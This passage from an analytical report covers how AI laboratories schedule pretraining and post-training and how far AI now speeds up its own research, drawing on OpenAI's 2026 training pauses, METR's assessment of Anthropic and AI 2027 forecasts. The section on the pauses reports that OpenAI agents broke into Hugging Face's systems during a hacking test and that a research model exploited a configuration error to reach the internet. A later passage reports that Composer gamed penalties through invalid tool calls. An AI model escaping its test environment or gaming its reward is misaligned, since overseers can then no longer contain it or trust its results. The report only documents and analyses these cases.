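| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A larger base can lower the loss substantially. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI presented as a step up in pretraining, had a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's, whereas o3's was only 0.002 below. Together with the large differences in capability, this makes it likely that OpenAI built o1 and o3 by applying much more reinforcement learning to GPT-4o's base, or to a lightly updated version of it. The three Claude models fit the same explanation.

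But two models can have equal loss without sharing weights. OpenAI described GPT-4o as a new model trained on text, images and sound together, yet its base scored close to GPT-4's. A laboratory can spend a pretraining run on making a model cheaper or teaching it to handle images without improving how well it predicts text. The measurements show when bases got better at predicting text, but they can miss training runs that had other aims.

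OpenAI's base models improved slowly until early 2026 and much faster afterwards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 published loss values. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. An improvement the size of GPT-4.5's would have taken about 15 months at the earlier rate and takes a little over two at the later one.

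*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the chart that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This fits Epoch AI's earlier inference that OpenAI built GPT-5 by expanding post-training on a smaller model. It also suggests that a later knowledge cutoff is weak evidence of a better base model. GPT-5.2's cutoff was about 11 months later than GPT-5.1's, yet its base was hardly better than GPT-4's at predicting text.

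The base models improved from GPT-5.3 on. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, connects this change with a model that OpenAI called Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem with Spud, and had the base for GPT-6.2 five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so this would leave enough time for another big run, perhaps overlapping with other work. gw offers this as a working explanation and does not claim to know that it is right.

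OpenAI has confirmed only parts of this account. It told reporters that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That suggests a new base model, although "training run" can also mean reinforcement learning.

As the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out, the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve could be partly an artefact. The test set is small, as OpenAI concedes, and its text comes from OpenAI's own code. A base model given extra training on code, as Cursor did with the model behind Composer 2, would do better on this test even if it were no better at predicting other text. Part of the improvement since February could therefore come from continued pretraining on code rather than from entirely new base models.

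OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2's. OpenAI published the chart five days after it released GPT-6.2, so the company already had a better base model.

The number of Claude models released in 2026 does not by itself rule out separate pretraining for many of them. IT之家 reports Kaplan's statement that most of these models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its top speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so a laboratory with several such clusters could pretrain several bases a year. For Anthropic, these figures weaken the common argument that laboratories must be reusing bases because they cannot afford to pretrain a new one for every release.

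### Updates under an unchanged name

OpenAI also updates its models between named releases. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its release, all involving new post-training and aimed at personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's release notes, which count updates slightly differently, list six from August 2024 to April 2025. The gaps between those six ranged from 22 to 78 days, nearly the same range as the gaps between OpenAI's main releases in 2026.

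Some of the apparent acceleration in OpenAI's releases may therefore be a change in naming. In 2024 the company was already putting new weights into ChatGPT every month or two, but it called each version GPT-4o. The 2026 models did bring larger improvements than most of those updates.

OpenAI says that for these updates, its researchers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined the promising ones into a single candidate. The candidate went through automated tests, hands-on use by staff and safety tests that could block a release, then a trial with a small share of users. Ordinary updates received a lighter review than major releases. OpenAI tested for severe risks, such as biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier. It used outside red-teaming only for those models and for risky new products. After the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter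 its users, OpenAI said it would also let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

OpenAI took two days to release the April update and about 24 hours to restore the old version, because it had to keep ChatGPT stable during the change. If other releases take as long, OpenAI would need a faster way to switch models before it could update ChatGPT on anything like Cursor's five-hour cycle.

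OpenAI's release notes are incomplete. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced one GPT-4o update with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it could not yet describe in detail how the responses differed. It did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle. On 2 May it promised to communicate even subtle updates in future. Five weeks later, OpenAI reported in the notes that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, after automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier without an entry in the notes, so users might never have learned of it if the fault had not occurred.

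Since then, most of the updates that OpenAI lists under an unchanged name have gone to its "Instant" models, which answer without long reasoning. GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant each received at least one style update in the first half of 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant after only 13 days. The notes list no comparable updates to the reasoning models sold alongside them, which OpenAI replaced with new numbered versions. One plausible reason is that a little post-training can change a model's tone, while improving its reasoning takes a longer run.

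Users can also notice a change when a model's weights stay the same. In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's personality. The same month, it reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on each answer and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting, which it restored in February. An outsider who ran the same test before and after that mistake could have concluded that OpenAI had deployed worse weights.

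xAI has made a bolder claim. When the company released a beta of Grok 4.20 in February 2026, its founder, Elon Musk, said the model could learn rapidly and would improve every week. A weekly schedule could involve new post-training, but xAI could also deliver weekly improvements through prompts and tools. Musk's statement does not establish that Grok learns continuously from its users.

Leaks are even harder to use. *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on 2 November, claimed that OpenAI was secretly testing GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its coding tool. The evidence was one customer's bill, which attributed 19.8% of their usage to the new model. OpenAI released a model of that name 15 days later, which makes the bill more credible. But the article also predicted that Anthropic's next models would be called Fable 5.5 and Mythos 5.5, and the ones released a week later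 were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Even if the bill was genuine, it would not show that OpenAI deploys intermediate checkpoints from a continuing RL run, a common theory among outsiders. Some Codex users may have received a finished model early, as in the small user trials OpenAI described in 2025. Cursor and the Allen Institute have said that they release checkpoints and then continue training from them, but OpenAI has not said, for instance, that GPT-5.5 began as a later checkpoint of GPT-5.4. Its 2025 account of post-training starts from a base model, which would also be consistent with repeating post-training for every release.

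### What the training pauses revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also finding signs that Astra, then unreleased, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped some of its training. It stopped more in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

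| What OpenAI stopped | What continued | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| RL on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Other research and training, and products for customers | By 18 August |
| Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | 28 August |
| RL training and internal use of its frontier models, from about 20 September | Products for customers | 1 October |

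OpenAI did not pause all research, training or customer-facing products during the first pause, according to its newsletter post *pacing our model development*. The September pause ended after 11 days, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused some higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

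The August disclosures give the clearest view of how OpenAI's projects overlap. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra was released, explains that OpenAI had held back larger RL runs for "future versions of Astra". OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, so it was apparently already training Astra's successors when customers received the first version. It is unclear how far that run had progressed before the hold, since OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August and "restarted" two weeks later.

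This is evidence of ongoing RL work, but hardly of a continuous training loop. OpenAI could stop a run for weeks while people kept using GPT-5.6, because the run was not supplying new weights to that model. By contrast, when Cursor's loop stops, the deployed model stops improving within hours. OpenAI also described runs of different sizes, with planned starts and conditions for going ahead, and it could delay the largest one while smaller runs continued.

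The pauses barely show in the release dates. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, which matches OpenAI's median gap, even though the company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol during the September pause and must have trained it earlier. The next gap between main releases was 75 days, but the gap before GPT-5.6 was at least as long, and OpenAI had announced no pause then. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after disclosing its own pause and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. A laboratory with several models in progress can stop training for a week or two without visibly interrupting its releases.

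The new safeguards have also made RL more expensive. OpenAI now monitors all RL training that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If the price of a whole update rose by 20%, the square-root rule would lengthen the best interval between updates by about 10%, so the direct effect on the schedule should be small. An incident that stops every run at once costs more than the monitoring, and is more likely to happen at laboratories that train almost without a break.

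### Overlapping runs and frozen releases

The evidence fits a schedule of overlapping projects better than one continuously trained model or a series of models trained one after another. While customers use one model, the laboratory tests its successor, runs reinforcement learning on later versions and pretrains a new base model. Each release keeps the same weights until the developer replaces or updates it. OpenAI's statements support most of this description. The evidence is thinner for Anthropic, and for Google it consists mostly of release dates.

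Post-training appears to be the part of the pipeline that changes most often. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI frequently updated its post-training on base models that seldom improved, which resembled the schedule the cost formula gives for a developer with both cheap and expensive updates. In 2026, its base models improved quickly too. Cheap updates evidently did not remove the need for new pretraining once OpenAI had found a way to make pretraining worth its cost.

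Outsiders still cannot tell which of the leading closed models were built from which. A table of losses suggests that o1 and GPT-4o share a base, but it does not show whether GPT-5.4's post-training continued from GPT-5.3's weights or started again. This matters for forgetting and for safety, because a fault learned in one version can pass to the next only if the developer reuses its weights or trains on its outputs. The laboratories also do not disclose how many candidates they abandon, how much of their RL data comes from users, or how often they change weights without announcing it. OpenAI had to mention its largest RL run because its agents got outside their test.

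## AI that improves its own training

In a self-improving training loop, a model may write training data, speed up training code, or research how to build the next model. So far, small models have improved in experiments by training on data they wrote themselves, and faster code has saved Google about 1% of a model's training time. Automated research may have nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, though the company has withheld most of the evidence.

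### Models that write their own lessons

Adam Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL, the 2025 system that Google built on for its "dreaming" stage, by giving a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a short passage and asking it to write notes on what followed from the text. The software trained a small adapter on these notes, then asked the model questions about the passage without showing it the text again. The model wrote several sets of notes for each passage, and the software kept those that led to the most correct answers and trained the model to write more like them.

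Before any training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passages themselves raised this to only 33.5%, while training on the model's first, unselected notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of selection, the score reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from training on notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

SEAL does nothing to prevent forgetting. When the model studied passages one after another, it got steadily worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. The method is also slow. Testing a single set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing a thousand in a row would take 8 to 12 hours.

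Even without forgetting, this loop would soon run short of material. The notes can restate and connect what is in the passage but can't add facts missing from both the passage and the model. Someone also has to provide questions with known answers, which is easier in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

In a later experiment, a model changed other models' weights directly, without using training data. Hindustan Times reports that Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators claimed in a blog post of 2 November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had repaired a known bug in a small language model by adjusting its weights, which raised the small model's score on a popular mathematics test sixfold. Astra also set the weights of a Go-playing model directly. But the models it edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and it did not edit itself. Fazl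 Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training data included similar experiments by people.

### Faster training code

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program and a test that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve runs each changed program and scores it with the test, so no person has to judge the results. The highest-scoring programs become the starting points for the next proposals.

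AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication routine used in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. The routine presumably took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they do little to produce further savings, because a Gemini model that took 1% less time to train is no better at finding the next one. They also have little effect on the retraining schedule, since under the square-root rule, an update that costs 1% less shortens the best interval between updates by about half a percent.

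Progress looks much faster on a test that Anthropic uses, in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small language model. Anthropic's best model achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A laboratory couldn't speed up a real training run 52-fold, which would cut the cost of a $500 million run to less than $10 million, because its engineers have already spent years improving its training code. The test starts from simple code that nobody has tuned. It therefore measures how good Claude has become at this kind of engineering, but gives little indication of how much more efficient a laboratory's own code could become.

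*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its models also helped design its Jalapeño chip, and that Codex with Astra now helps to program it. On selected parts of an open-weight OpenAI model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. A new chip leaves more room for improvement than Google's well-tuned routines, because nobody has had years to optimise programs for it. The gains should shrink as the easy improvements are used up.

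### AI agents as researchers

Automated research has more room to grow because it can find better ways to train models, not just make the existing method cheaper. A researcher picks a question, such as whether a different mix of data would improve a model's reasoning. AI agents write the code, start small training runs, read the results and suggest what to try next. People decide which findings are solid enough to use in the next large run. The resulting model then takes over as the agent. If AI did all of this without people, it would be recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as AI systems autonomously designing, building and training their own successors.

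OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people guiding it at the start and as it works. People still set the research priorities. Liberty reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. These figures measure how much the agents ran, which can increase without producing any useful research. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

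Anthropic has an index that measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work and people supervise it. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index relies partly on Claude's assessment of its own contribution.

Both laboratories set their own milestones and measured their own progress towards them. Staff surveys are not a reliable alternative. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made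 them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but that does not make people better at estimating their effect.

Counts of code are more objective, but they measure the wrong thing. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By September, Claude's share had passed 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), and the average engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

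Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, explains why such numbers are hard to interpret. In his example, researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every result needs a fixed amount of each. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many results, with twice as much code. But the volume of code has risen 45-fold, so either code has replaced some of the other work, for instance by letting people try an idea instead of arguing about it, or much of the code does little for research. Research would speed up by more than a factor of two only if code has replaced other work.

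### What the companies stand to gain

Mowshowitz read Anthropic's S-1 closely. In his paraphrase, "closing the loop" is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Such filings list many ways a company might fail, because investors can sue over an omitted risk, so a warning about rivals is weaker evidence than a spending plan.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, described a similar incentive in September. He called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said it had raised productivity so much that OpenAI had brought some of its plans forward by six months.

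Liberty asks whether a private lead of this kind grows faster than it spreads to competitors. If each unreleased model helps build the next before rivals catch up with the last, the leader could stay ahead even while selling its older models to everyone. Up to June 2026, however, the lead in capabilities changed hands about every seven weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a compounding advantage. But that count covers only released models and ends before most of the speed-up that METR measured.

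The same incentive encourages secrecy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed so much from METR's published findings because the details were commercially sensitive. Publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", he said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### When a loop sustains itself

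A better model speeds up research, and faster research produces a better model. Whether this process fades or accelerates depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Suppose any percentage increase in research speed raises the next model's capability by the same percentage. Then the process fades if a 10% gain in capability speeds up research by less than 10%, and accelerates if it speeds up research by more than 10%.

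The numbers in the table are invented. In both halves, the first model makes research 20% faster than it was without AI. Each gain in capability brings a gain in research speed that is half as large on the left and one and a half times as large on the right.

| Model | Fading loop: gain in speed | Research speed | Accelerating loop: gain in speed | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.20 | 20% | 1.20 |
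| 2 | 10% | 1.32 | 30% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.39 | 45% | 2.26 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1.42 | 67.5% | 3.79 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 1.44 | 101% | 7.63 |

The fading loop levels off at about 1.46. Research remains about 46% faster than before, but AI adds no further speed unless people find a new way to use it. The accelerating loop can't keep accelerating forever either, because shortages of chips or ideas would eventually reduce the return on each gain.

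A laboratory can't tell which series it is on from one measurement of research speed. After two models, the speeds are 1.32 and 1.56, and estimates of real research speed have error margins far wider than the difference between them. The laboratory needs to know whether the speed keeps rising, and by how much each time.

The real loop is harder to sustain than the table suggests, because a gain in researchers' speed produces a much smaller gain in capability. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that capability depends on how much computing goes into training and how well the training methods use it. If each normally contributes one unit of progress per year and computing stays at one, doubling the total from two units to four requires methods to improve three times as fast. That is the top of Cotra's estimate of 2 to 3 times.

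Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(research labour × computing for experiments)

Without extra chips, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates the speed-up in labour needed today at roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

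On these assumptions, a model that makes researchers 20% faster speeds up the discovery of methods by about 10% and overall progress by about 5%. For the loop to keep going, that extra 5% of progress has to produce agents that make researchers another 20% faster. This is demanding but possible, because a small improvement can turn an agent that usually fails at a week-long task into one that usually succeeds.

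### How strong the loop is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month. It did put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He would have expected those scores to climb if agents were making each generation much better at research.

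METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company between August and October, with access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its main public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

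Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The estimate also rests mostly on tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone looking only at the models Anthropic has released could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate.

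METR tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Other causes probably did more in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. The public has to take this attribution largely on trust because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so the cause of the acceleration is less well established than the acceleration itself.

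Staff reports fit METR's conclusion. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure is close to Cotra's ten, but people estimate such gains badly, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

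Naam and METR may both be right. OpenAI and Anthropic could be progressing at different speeds. A general index can also rise quickly while scores on hard research tasks stay flat, because agents can speed up research by taking over its routine parts. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people rather than agents working alone.

### Anthropic's changing warning

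Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists three conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline rate. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Progress must also seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues, which is close to the condition for a self-sustaining loop.

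Anthropic revised the statements about the threshold in its S-1 twice in about two weeks. The day before the second revision, it assessed one model against the threshold.

| Document | What Anthropic said about the threshold |
|---|---|
| S-1, 26 October | It had not designated any current model as exceeding it, and might notice a large acceleration only afterwards |
| First amendment, 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the definition, and had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards |
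| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | It does not consider this model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| Second amendment, 10 November | It has met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner explains that the last two statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading. It makes sense for the policy to let Anthropic act on expectations, because benchmarks show how fast research was going when the latest models were being developed, and a laboratory that waited for a clear trend would respond months late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

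The determination supersedes the September system card, and Anthropic may have been close to the threshold even earlier. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

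None of this refutes Cunningham and colleagues, because a training loop can double a company's pace just before it levels off. Anthropic expects further acceleration and METR saw no sign of a ceiling, but neither has published a series of measurements long enough to show that each gain is at least as large as the one before.

### Faster research with frozen models

Anthropic can benefit from this loop without changing a released model. Between July and October 2026 it finished training three internal models, which METR lists under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. All three were still unreleased when METR published its assessment, which attributes the recent acceleration and the rise in reported productivity to them. Customers could have used the same version of Claude throughout those months without slowing the research. Between models, the laboratory accumulates code, experimental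 results and better training recipes, which affect the weights only when it trains the next model.

A laboratory can gain by delaying a model's release, since rivals then have to do their research with a weaker one. The laboratory loses sales while it waits, so the advantage has to be worth more than the lost revenue.

The loop gives laboratories a reason to train new models more often. When research moves twice as fast, a model of a given age is about twice as far behind what the laboratory could now train. Doubling the staleness cost in the square-root rule shortens the best interval between $500 million updates from 10 months to about 7. The developer still releases a series of frozen models, but at shorter intervals.

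Testing has to keep up with this shorter interval. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next. Most of the release tests described earlier come too late to catch faults before then, because a model can write training code inside the company for weeks before any customer sees it. Even if the company never releases the model, a fault in it could reach its successor through the data or code it wrote.

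### What holds the loop back

AI agents use chips both for their own inference and for running experiments, and these uses compete with serving paying customers and with large training runs. If a laboratory gives its agents ten times as much inference but no more computing for experiments, Cotra's formula implies that discoveries come only about three times as fast. More efficient training code helps a little because it lets the same chips run more experiments.

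Experiments also take time to run, which limits how much AI agents can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and coding and five waiting for a model to train. Agents that do the first part ten times as fast would cut the project to five and a half weeks, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Even if they did it instantly, the project would still take five weeks, a speed-up of 2 times. Laboratories can reduce the wait by testing ideas on smaller models or running more experiments at once, but the benefits of some methods only appear at full size.

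METR saw no evidence of limits, whether in computing, data or new methods, that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, and its researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

Weak reward signals could be the hardest limit to overcome. AlphaEvolve works because a program's running time can be measured in seconds. The value of a research idea may become clear only after months, and small experiments give noisy results. If an agent tests 1,000 useless changes to a training recipe and 5% look good by chance, it will report about 50 improvements. Running ten times as many experiments produces ten times as many flukes, and checking them takes more computing power. Training agents to be better researchers has the same problem, because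 the reward has to distinguish a real discovery from a result that only scores well. Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls, and a research agent has many more ways to satisfy a flawed measure.

Companies can also choose to slow the loop down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic later postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company first wanted to protect its weights better and do more alignment work, and that it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He has also called for laws that would limit recursive self-improvement and require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Anthropic told investors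 that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

A company that believes what it says about the incentive will find it hard to keep up such restraint alone. Amodei described a six-week delay as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If research moves twice as fast as before, six weeks of it is worth twelve at the old pace. Anthropic will lose less than that because it can continue its smaller experiments while it waits for January, but a company that pauses alone loses more as the loop speeds up.

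## What forecasters have predicted about continuous training

If AI keeps speeding up research, laboratories may solve continual learning sooner than past progress suggests. Several people predicted in 2025 and early 2026 how continual learning would develop, and the dates for a few of their predictions have passed. Some predictions describe what an AI system will be able to do, such as learn a job over six months. Others describe how its developer will train it, such as by changing its weights every day. A company could achieve either without the other.

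In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a human brain does. A year later, there was still no public evidence of one. Smaller companies had gone further with narrower products. Besides Cursor's loop for its coding models, a start-up called Trajectory had opened a platform that automatically retrains an open-weight model on feedback from a customer's product. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that two of Trajectory's customers, Harvey and Rogo, use the platform to teach models the finer details of analysing contracts and valuing companies. Gradient Flow expects weight updates to be adopted first in high-volume work with clear feedback.

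### The model that never finishes training

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, imagines month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain might build superhuman AI. It predicts that by late 2025 "finishes training" will be "a bit of a misnomer", because developers will frequently train models on more data or partly retrain them to fix weaknesses. In the scenario's January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model "built to never really finish training". OpenBrain updates the model's weights every day, using data that the previous day's version produced.

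Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, counted the first prediction as correct. They noted that companies were releasing models more often, and they thought GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably shared a base model, though they acknowledged that this was an outsiders' guess. The prediction was fairly safe, since OpenAI had already been updating GPT-4o under the same name for months when the scenario appeared. It was also vague. One reader had taken "frequently" to mean daily or weekly training on the latest news, and gave the prediction a B or B-minus.

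Agent-2 is due in January 2027. Much of its description would fit any large RL run, in which the weights change many times a day and the latest version produces the next batch of data. Agent-2 differs because its training has no planned end and the copies already working inside OpenBrain keep switching to the new weights. The company does not release it to the public, so outsiders could confirm a real equivalent only through a leak or a disclosure.

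Disclosures by METR and OpenAI in 2026 suggest that laboratories were still training separate models in distinct runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and Agent-2 would become about 32, moving Agent-2 to December 2027.

Even a clearly wrong prediction would not count heavily against the AI 2027 scenario. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He thinks a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely to come true.

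The scenario's predictions about self-improvement may be closer to schedule. It predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February, its authors judged that actual progress was behind that pace, but METR has since estimated that Anthropic's overall progress has nearly doubled. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post responding to the scenario, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. Whether that prediction proves correct will depend on whether AI that speeds up research under human supervision counts as "meaningfully" improving itself.

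### Learning a job by 2032, or by 2028

Patel (2025), who called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", gave even odds in June 2025 that by 2032 there will be AI that "learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. His example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. An employer could recognise this result, which makes the prediction easier to test than most.

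Patel compares today's methods to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that a developer could train a model to recognise a certain kind of cell on one laboratory's slides, but a job contains many small tasks like this, and building a training run for each would cost more than it was worth. He argued that human workers are valuable partly because they don't need a training run built for each task.

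Patel's prediction for 2032 is not yet due, and nothing deployed by December 2026 came close to meeting it. In the same post, he made a smaller prediction that a "broken early version" of continual learning would appear well before anything that learns like a person. That has held up, since the products from Cursor and Trajectory fit the description. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel about the importance of the problem, but its account gives no date to check.

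Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that he gave the same milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2028. He expects AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up research so much that flexible learning follows within the year. His date therefore depends on when AI automates programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for a similar programming milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, which by his reasoning would again put continual learning at around the end of 2028.

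One outcome can favour one forecaster over another, though it cannot prove a 50% forecast wrong. If the chance of success is the same every year, Patel's even odds by the end of 2032 imply about a 28% chance by the end of 2028. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Kokotajlo's 50% forecast would score 0.25 whether or not AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2028, while Patel would score 0.08 if it does not and 0.52 if it does.

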